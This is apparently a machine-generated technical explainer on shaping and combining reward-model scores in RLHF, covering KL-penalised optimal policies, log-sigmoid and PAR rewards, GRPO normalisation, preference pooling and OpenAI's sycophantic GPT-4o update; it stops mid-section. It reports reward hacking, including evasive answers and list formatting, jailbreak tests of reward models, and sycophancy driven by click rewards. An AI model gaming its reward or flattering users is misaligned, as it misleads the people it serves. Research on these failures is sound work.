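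Selection also depends only on which solution scores highest. Two rules can rank the other solutions differently, or pick different solutions with the same final answer, without changing measured accuracy. Training depends on the size of the rewards for all the sampled solutions, and in PURE each step has its own return. Differences between rules that don't affect accuracy in selection can therefore change which steps training makes more likely.

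Fan and colleagues used one reward model both to train models and to choose among their answers. For models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, training on the minimum step score and then taking the most common of 16 answers was about five points more accurate than using the reward model to choose the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, choosing with the reward model was about two points more accurate. They suggest that a weak model may occasionally write a good answer that the reward model can pick out, but be unable to learn to write such answers reliably.

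These studies don't establish how much of the difference in sensitivity comes from training itself. Lightman and colleagues compared the product with the minimum, both of which penalise a single bad step heavily. The failures in training involved sums and means, which let good steps make up for a bad one. A sum might also do badly in selection if the solutions varied enough in length, as answers A and B do. The studies also used different reward models, language models and problems, and PURE changed both how scores are combined and how credit is divided among steps.

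Training a model to maximise the product could encourage it to leave out sound steps, even though the product has a good record in selection. Maximising the product's logarithm means maximising the sum of the scores' logarithms, and the logarithm of any score below 1 is negative. Including a sound step with a score of 0.9 would therefore lower the total by 0.105.

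## Rescaling reward-model scores before training a language model

When people compare whole answers, a reward model usually gives each answer a single score, so there are no step scores to combine. Developers still often change the scores before training a language model on them. They may subtract an average, divide by a measure of spread, cap the highest scores or squash all scores into a fixed range. None of these changes reverses the order of two scores, but some affect what the model learns.

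### What a KL penalty makes the best policy

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average score minus β times the divergence from a reference model. For a prompt x, the policy that does this best has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of writing answer y, and r(x, y) is the answer's score. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × exp(r/β) over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the objective for one prompt:

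average of [r − β log(π/π_ref)] = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* gives the highest value.

Adding a constant c to every score for one prompt multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels. The constant can differ between prompts. Each answer receives it once, whatever its length, so it doesn't favour long answers in the way that a constant added to every step of an episode can favour long episodes.

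Multiplying every score by the same positive number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, because r and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β. A nonlinear transformation changes the target itself, because it changes some gaps between scores more than others.

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give each of three answers, which score 0, 2 and 6. The sigmoid in the last two rows is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model.

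| Reward used in training | Answer scored 0 | Answer scored 2 | Answer scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% |
| Score plus 100 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% |
| Half the score (the same as β = 2) | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus 2 | 7.4% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus 2 | 20.7% | 30.3% | 49.0% |

The gap between the top two plain scores is twice the gap between the bottom two, and changing β keeps that ratio. The log-sigmoid makes the top gap less than half the bottom one, so the plain scores can't produce the fourth row at any value of β.

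Real training only approaches this target and usually stops early. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that developers estimate the penalty from sampled answers and often clip it. Clipping makes training steadier but introduces an error that more data doesn't remove.

### Why the log-sigmoid

Comparisons can't settle which transformation to use, because every increasing one ranks the answers in the same order. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, therefore started from what the trained model should do. They wanted it to answer as the reference model would if someone threw away every answer that wasn't good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each answer should then be proportional to

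π_ref(y | x) × P(good | x, y)

They allow an exponent of 1/β on the second factor to control how strongly goodness counts. Matching this to the formula for the best policy gives

reward = log P(good | x, y)

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. If the reference answer's score is r_ref, the Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of this the sigmoid of r − r_ref, so the reward is

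log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

In the three-answer example, the reference is the answer scored 2. The answers' chances of beating it are 12%, 50% and 98%, and the trained model's probabilities of giving each answer are proportional to these chances.

Subtracting the reference score matters because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The reward model could equally have scored the three answers 100, 102 and 106. The log-sigmoid of each of those scores is almost exactly 0, so training without the subtraction would barely distinguish the answers.

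The transformation has the most effect on the highest scores. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the plain scores multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid scores multiplies it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, so a tenfold shift would mostly reflect noise.

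The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line well below the reference score and almost flat well above it, so the developer's choice of reference determines when an answer counts as good enough. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues set the reference using variations of "I can't answer that". A refusal would be too low a standard for helpfulness, so they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the untrained model's scores.

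They tested the rule on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They repeated the training with many values of β to compare models equally far from the reference model. At every distance, models trained on transformed scores beat the reference model's answers more often than those trained on raw scores. This was true both when a larger reward model not used in training scored the answers and when a bigger PaLM 2 model chose between pairs of them. The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the one used in training, so it may share some of its mistakes.

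Training on the transformed scores also produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores. Models trained on the plain scores had picked up habits that the reward models scored too highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. These habits were much less common in models trained on the transformed scores.

Wang and colleagues then tested each half of the rule separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the formula. Using the log-sigmoid without the subtraction did worse than the plain scores.

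### Adding scores for several qualities

Developers often want answers to be good in several ways, and they usually combine the scores for each quality in a weighted sum. A very high score on one quality can then make up for a poor score on another. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two answers, giving the chance that each beats a reference answer on each of two qualities.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
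|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good on the first quality | 90% | 45% |
| Chance of being good on the second quality | 90% | 99% |
| Sum of plain scores, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Chance of being good on both, if independent | 81% | 45% |

The plain scores for A and B add up to the same total, so training on their sum would not favour either answer. The log-sigmoid turns each score into the logarithm of a probability, so the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the product of those probabilities, shown in the last row. At β = 1, training on this sum multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 1.8.

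The product of the two probabilities is the chance that an answer is good on both helpfulness and harmlessness only if the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer. This assumption allows helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict across answers. It fails if, for example, people who find a particular answer unhelpful also tend to find it harmful. The separate reward models don't contain the information needed to correct for this.

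The transformed scores need no weights, but the choice of reference scores has a similar effect. Lowering the reference score for helpfulness makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates more on harmlessness. The developer still has to decide how much each quality matters, including when adding another reward, such as one fitted to users' thumbs-ups.

Wang and colleagues compared their sum of transformed scores with the best of nine weighted sums of untransformed scores. An answer won if it beat the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better both when used to train a model and when used to pick the best of up to 191 answers from an unchanged model. It also did better in training runs that stayed close to the original model, where little reward hacking can develop, so they attribute that part of the gain to requiring both qualities. The advantage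 was much larger in runs that moved further away.

### Five shaping rules under one penalty

The log-sigmoid has a ceiling of 0 but no floor, so a very bad answer can still receive a large negative reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their rule, Preference as Reward or PAR, is

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. With several such answers, the rule averages the results. The reward is then the reward model's own estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

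Fu and colleagues give two reasons for this shape. New answers initially score about the same as the reference answers, where the sigmoid is steepest, so the model learns quickly at first. The ceiling later limits what it can gain from extreme scores. A ceiling also helps PPO, a common training algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts returns. Large rewards make the critic's errors large and erratic, and those errors carry over into the policy's updates. Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They used a discount factor of 0.999, which makes that limit a million, too loose to reveal much about their experiments. Their measurements are better evidence, since the critic's loss was steadier with PAR.

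They trained Google's Gemma2-2B under each rule on about 33,000 examples, with β fixed at 0.005. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, before reinforcement learning. The length-adjusted win rates below come from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The original model has a win rate of 50% by definition and an average answer length of 899 on the benchmark's measure.

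| Rule | Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | r | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardise | (r − running mean) / running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clip | r, kept within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | Wang and colleagues' rule | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max | (r − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far) | 67.0% | 1,159 |
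| PAR | sigmoid(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The first three rules produced severe reward hacking. In an example from a similar run on plain scores, a user asks the model to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and the model describes beaches, snorkelling and spas without giving any prices. Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the upper limit rises with the scores.

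Min-max did almost as well as PAR, although it is linear at any one moment. In the formula for the best policy, subtracting the lowest score changes nothing, and dividing by the range has the same effect as multiplying β by the range. Much of the gain in this comparison may therefore come from making the rewards smaller relative to the penalty, and a larger β with the plain scores might achieve some of it. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 without any shaping, and the win rate improved. A fairer comparison would tune β for each rule, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared models at equal distances from the reference. This difference in tuning may also help explain why the log-sigmoid did well in their tests and badly in this one, though the models and data differed too.

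The curve of the sigmoid also barely changes the best policy when β is as small as 0.005. In the three-answer example, the top two PAR rewards differ by 0.48. Dividing that by 0.005 gives 96, so the best policy would still choose the top answer practically every time. The benefit in these runs probably came mostly from how the model learned on its way to that policy.

Further tests support the use of a ceiling. When Fu and colleagues trained for twice as long, the win rate fell under min-max but held up under PAR. The reward model's estimated preference matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8 but became unreliable above that. A single reference answer worked about as well as ten, while a sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

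PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. On Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with plain scores and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, the win rate ended slightly higher with plain scores, at 84% compared with 81% with PAR. Fu and colleagues think the smaller effect supports their view that PAR works partly by steadying the critic. They also report that PAR does little to improve the best model saved during a run. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right time.

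### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each one gets the advantage

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Adding a constant to all of a question's rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages this formula gives. If four answers score 5.00 and four score 5.01, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. A difference that may be only noise in the reward model then affects training as much as a clear success. When training includes a KL penalty, dividing one question's rewards by 0.33 is like cutting the penalty's coefficient β to a third for that question alone.

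*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions, since the standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also removes a division by answer length that reduces the per-token penalty for long wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the undivided advantage is the same, except for a constant factor (8/7 with eight answers), as the one from an older method that compares each answer with the average of the others.

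The effect is easiest to see when a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The last two columns show the average absolute value of the eight advantages.

| Right and wrong answers | Mean subtracted | Also divided | Average size, undivided | Average size, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 7 wrong | +0.88 and −0.13 | +2.65 and −0.38 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 4 right, 4 wrong | +0.50 and −0.50 | +1 and −1 | 0.50 | 1 |
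| 7 right, 1 wrong | +0.13 and −0.88 | +0.38 and −2.65 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

After the division, an evenly split group still has larger advantages on average than a lopsided one, though the ratio between them falls from 2.3 to 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the divided formula as giving most weight to questions that are almost decided and very little to evenly split ones, but that is true only of the single odd answer in a lopsided group, not of the group as a whole.

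One reply to the objection is that the weighting has a precise meaning. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises a question's success rate p, while GRPO maximises 2 arcsin(√p). A small gain in the success rate is therefore worth

1 / √(p(1 − p))

times as much under GRPO. This is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at either 1% or 99%. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every question, but they push on different questions along the way. The paper concludes that the difficulty bias is not an accidental side effect. It may still be unwanted, because the formula favours questions the model has almost mastered as strongly as those it almost always fails.

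These weights are consistent with the averages in the table. They apply to each point of improvement in the success rate, and the same change to a model usually moves that rate less when it is already close to 0% or 100%.

In practice, small groups limit the effect. With eight answers and right-or-wrong rewards, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33, so the division multiplies an advantage by at most about 3. If all eight answers get the same reward, the question contributes nothing. A question with a 1% success rate produces a group with both right and wrong answers only about 8% of the time.

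*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured both effects during training. When a group contributed, the division multiplied its advantages by an average of 2.84 for questions the study classed as unlearnable, about 17% more than the average of 2.43 for easy questions. But the unlearnable questions contributed in an average of only 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones, so how often a question gave the model anything to learn from mattered more than the size of the multiplier.

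Removing the division doesn't make the weighting neutral either. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong biases the advantages, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it. If a question has a 1% success rate, a right answer scores 0.99 above the question's true average. In a group of eight, though, the right answer raises the group's mean, so its undivided advantage can't exceed 0.875. If the success rate is 90%, a right answer scores only 0.1 above the true average, but a mixed group contains at least one wrong answer, so the advantage is never below 0.125. The formula therefore undervalues right answers to hard questions and overvalues those to easy ones.

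### A sigmoid that stopped learning

Squashing scores into a fixed range can also remove differences that the model needs to learn from. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained video-generation models to produce more realistic motion. Their rewards came from networks trained to tell real videos from generated ones, not from human feedback, but they also had to choose how to convert scores into rewards. Each network produces an unbounded score, and the sigmoid of that score is the network's estimate of the probability that the video is real.

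Ye and colleagues report, without figures, that training on the sigmoid of the scores effectively stalled, while training on the plain scores worked. When the network is confident that two videos are fake, it might score them −8 and −6, and the sigmoid shrinks the difference between them from 2 to 0.002. Each advantage was a video's reward minus the mean reward of the generated videos, so all the advantages were close to zero.

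Their rule differed from PAR in two ways that could explain why PAR didn't stall. They applied the sigmoid to the score itself, without subtracting the score of a reference video, so nothing kept the scores near the steep part of the curve. They also didn't divide by the standard deviation, citing the difficulty bias. Dividing would have stretched even tiny differences back to the usual size, along with any noise. A log-sigmoid would have kept almost all of the difference between −8 and −6, since it is nearly straight at low scores.

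Ye and colleagues clipped the advantages to a fixed range, which prevents a single extreme score from dominating an update. Clipping leaves values inside the range unchanged, while a sigmoid compresses scores well before its output nears its limits.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

All the curves so far flatten the top of the scale. A developer who wants at least one very good answer out of several attempts needs a curve that does the opposite. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, studied this case. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but reduces the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. One remedy is to maximise pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. For a question with success rate p,

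pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A small gain in p raises this by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. Matrenok and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, maximising pass@k leads to the same best policy as ordinary training in which a right answer earns

k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹

instead of 1, where p* is the success rate of that best policy. They calculate p* before training, from how often the reference model solves the question. With k = 4, a right answer earns 2.9 if p* is 10%, 0.5 if it is 50% and 0.004 if it is 90%. Since only the ratio of reward to β matters, a developer could leave the rewards alone and give easy questions a larger β.

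Like GRPO's division, this factor rescales the rewards separately for each question, but it gives extra weight only to hard questions, while GRPO's division does so for both very easy and very hard ones. If a developer multiplied right-or-wrong rewards by this factor and then applied GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the factor would cancel.

For rewards on a continuous scale, the corresponding goal is to maximise the highest reward among k answers. This leads to a curved transformation with slope

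k × F(r)ᵏ⁻¹

at reward r, where F(r) is the fraction of the best policy's answers that score r or less. With k = 4, the slope is 0.5 at the median and 4 at the top, because improving an answer helps only if the other three are no better. The log-sigmoid's slope falls from nearly 1 for poor answers to nearly 0 for very good ones.

Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems and tested them on AIME 2026, a newer and harder competition. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually gave a smaller gain than ordinary training when the model had one attempt per problem, but a larger gain when it had many. They found the same pattern in programming, where the reward was the fraction of tests a program passed. In a comparison on mathematics, their version matched a method that needs at least k new answers per question during training, although theirs needed only one.

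When the reward is for correct answers or passed tests, a high value usually indicates success. If the same curve were applied to a reward model fitted to human preferences, it would give the most weight to the highest scores, which Fu and colleagues found to be the least reliable.

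## Pooling judgements from different people and sources

Each score from a reward model usually pools the judgements of many people, who may want different things. Suppose a group of people compare two answers, A and B, and value them as follows on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If everyone labels by their own preference, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a score difference of

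r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

in favour of A. Training then pushes the language model towards A, although B is almost as good for the majority and far better for everyone else. The labels record which answer each person prefers but not by how much, so the score would be the same if the majority thought B was worthless.

### Why pooled comparisons follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be who the rater was, what instructions she had or what day it was. They proved that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For n answers, the Borda count of answer a is

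BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b), summed over all answers b

where p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which a beats b, and an answer counts as beating itself half the time. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

The proof rests on what the loss looks like at its minimum. Setting its slope to zero for each answer gives

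Σ logistic(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

so the model predicts as many wins for each answer as people gave it. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow for a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking.) The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but when there are more, its ranking of two answers can depend on a third. This could happen if the example had a third answer, C, which everyone thinks is worse than B but the 40% still prefer to A.

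| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

B's score is now about 0.3 higher than A's, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. An engineer can therefore reverse the order of two answers by changing which other answers people compare them with.

Raters can exploit this too. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's Borda count drops to 0.43 and A comes first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how developers will use their labels may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

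Pooling can be harmless. If people's values differ from the average by random amounts with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers by average value. Problems arise when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This badly hurts the few users who need the money, while helping most users only slightly.

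An engineer could instead ask for numerical ratings and fit the reward model by least squares, which does converge to the average. But people give ratings inconsistently, and one person's 8 may be another's 6.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

To see the effect of hidden context in real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the criterion the rater used in each comparison.

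The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. Each pair had one safe answer and one that complied with the harmful request. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the compliant answer higher, and how often its ranking matched people's judgements of which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

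| Reward model | Trained on | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

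Adding the helpfulness comparisons made the reward model useful for ordinary prompts but also raised the jailbreak rate from 3.7% to 25.1%. A detailed answer to a harmful request is helpful in a sense, and in the pooled score that helpfulness can offset the harm.

The last four rows use the researchers' remedy, distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In the mean-and-variance version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

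P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution suggests that people, or their instructions, disagree about the answer.

The cautious rows rank each answer by the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. Suppose a safe answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a jailbroken one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The jailbroken answer has the higher mean but the lower cautious score, at −2.5 compared with −1.2 for the safe answer.

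Without the caution, both distributional models had higher jailbreak rates than the standard model, so the reduction came from the caution. The cautious models' rankings matched people's judgements of helpfulness about two percentage points less often than those of the standard model trained on both halves. The researchers tested only how the reward models ranked existing answers and didn't use the models to train a chatbot.

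They also measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. For the mean-and-variance model, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that a dataset mixes different standards, even if nobody recorded which standard each rater used. If that was recorded, the developer can train a separate reward model for each standard and choose explicitly how to combine them, for instance by adding log-sigmoid scores.

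Fitting a distribution can't recover information that the comparisons don't contain. If the data show only that A beats B 60% of the time, the formula requires the difference in means to be 0.25 times the combined spread. A small difference with a small spread fits this as well as a large difference with a large spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that when hidden context affects people's choices, no method can always recover the order of the average values from pairwise comparisons alone.

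Caution can also hurt the minority it might be expected to protect. Suppose mentioning Pell Grants is worth −0.1 to 80% of students and +1 to the other 20%, while leaving them out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning them has the higher average value, at 0.12, but a developer who judges each option by its worst 1% of outcomes would leave them out.

### How far the average can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result of pooling can get. They define the distortion of a training method as

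best achievable average value / average value under the trained policy

in the worst case over all possible groups of people. Choosing A in the opening example gives a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6.

Their bounds assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that people sometimes choose the answer they value less. Someone who values answers x and y at u(x) and u(y) chooses x with probability

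logistic(k × (u(x) − u(y)))

where k measures how consistently people choose. As in any Bradley-Terry fit, this noise carries the information about strength of preference. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. In the opening example, the majority would then choose A only 61% of the time, while the minority would choose B 99% of the time. Overall, A would win 37% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit would correctly put B ahead. A wins only when k is above about 16, at which point the minority would choose A about once in ten million comparisons.

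So the same people, with the same values, can produce opposite rankings depending on how consistently they answer. But noise doesn't solve the problem completely. The logistic curve flattens out, so someone who cares ten times as much about a difference doesn't choose her favourite ten times as reliably. Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a case that no method can solve. With k = 4.6, suppose 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly. The special answer has about 2.3 times the average value of any other, but no method can identify it from the win rates.

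In general, if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ)

which is about 2.34 at k = 4.6 and close to k/2 for large k. If each person makes several comparisons, the limit still holds for any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other by majority vote.

The table gives their bounds for two methods, assuming unlimited comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy.

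| Method | No limit on leaving the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | more than D, at most D² | can grow exponentially with k |

At k = 4.6, D² is about 5.5. The D² bound assumes that the two answers in each comparison come independently from the same distribution. If developers pair answers in a correlated way, the distortion of the reward-model method under a KL limit has no upper bound.

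The exponential result comes from a case in which most comparisons involve one answer that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model then scores two other answers mainly by how often they beat this one, and can put them in the wrong order. The KL limit keeps the trained model from giving the rare answer, so it has to choose between the two misordered answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the comparisons use answers drawn from the reference model, which is closer to common practice.

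These are worst-case guarantees, so Nash learning won't necessarily do better for a particular group. In the three-answer example, where everyone answers consistently, A beats both rivals by majority vote. Nash learning would therefore choose A, while the ordinary reward model would put B first, which has a higher average value than A.

### Is the average the right target?

Calling the choice of A a mistake assumes that the reward should track average value, and an average requires a common scale for different people's preferences. If one unit on the minority's scale is worth only a tenth of a unit on the majority's, the averages become 0.60 for A and 0.58 for B, which makes A the better answer. Comparisons between answers cannot establish how the scales relate. Majority voting needs no common scale because it gives each person's preference the same weight, however strong it is.

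Averaging also gives the most influence to whoever feels most strongly. This helps students who need a grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. An average also doesn't show how value is distributed. A's 0.60 means that 60% of people get exactly what they want and the rest get nothing. Gölz and colleagues consider a high average necessary for a model that serves a diverse group, but accept that it isn't enough. Someone who puts the worst-off first could reject the claim that it is necessary, because raising the lowest value may mean accepting a lower average.

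Their results still matter to a developer with a different target, because they show that the reward-model method doesn't reliably reach this target. A developer who wants majority rule, the highest average or protection for the worst-off has to choose a conversion rule that aims for that goal.

### Combining six kinds of feedback

Developers pool kinds of feedback as well as people. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested this on ten simulated control and driving tasks. A program generated all the feedback from each task's true reward:

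- ratings from 1 to 10;
- comparisons between clips;
- demonstrations by an expert agent;
- corrections, in which the expert improved on a clip;
- scores for groups of similar situations and actions;
- comparisons between such groups.

The researchers trained reward models by regression on the two kinds of scores and converted all other feedback into Bradley-Terry comparisons. For example, they treated each demonstration as preferred to a clip of random behaviour, which worked better than comparing demonstrations with other imperfect behaviour.

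Several kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Scores for groups of situations did well on most tasks and were the most robust to noise, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such scores would be hard to collect from people. The correlation between a learned reward and the true one poorly predicted how well the agent would perform. On a four-legged robot task, the agent did poorly despite a high correlation, while on a humanoid task, agents performed nearly as well as the expert with rewards that correlated much less.

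The researchers then trained agents on combinations of all six reward models, using either a plain average or one that gave less weight to uncertain models. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination did as well as the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single kind of feedback, and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen kinds would work better than combining all six.

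Episode length may explain part of the difference between the two tasks. HalfCheetah runs normally last a fixed number of steps, while a Walker2d run ends when the robot falls, so adding a constant to the reward at every step matters only on Walker2d. Ratings from 1 to 10 make the average reward per step positive, and mixing them with comparisons changes that constant.

Every kind of feedback in this study came from the same true reward, so the sources differed in form and noise but not in the goal they reflected. The results therefore provide little evidence about pooling feedback from sources with conflicting goals. The simulated comparisons were also based on each clip's discounted return, although regret fits people's choices better.

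### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into such a conflict with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

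OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the models' final behaviour. One update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

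Adding a new reward can reduce an old one's influence even if the old one's scores stay the same. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and the click reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If training adds the weighted click reward to the main reward, the flattering answer gets the higher total when the click reward's weight exceeds 0.25. In its account, OpenAI doesn't give the actual weights or explain how it turned clicks into rewards.

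OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so OpenAI was judging the update partly by the kind of signal used to train it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

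The cause remains uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI offers only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither explanation includes a comparison of models trained with and without the click reward, so the case doesn't show how much of the change in behaviour the clicks caused.

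### Adding a reward for hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran a comparison of this kind on a different model. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which users did for about 0.1% of messages. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example and raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%.

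They then trained three versions of a language model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the researchers didn't add up three scores for every answer.

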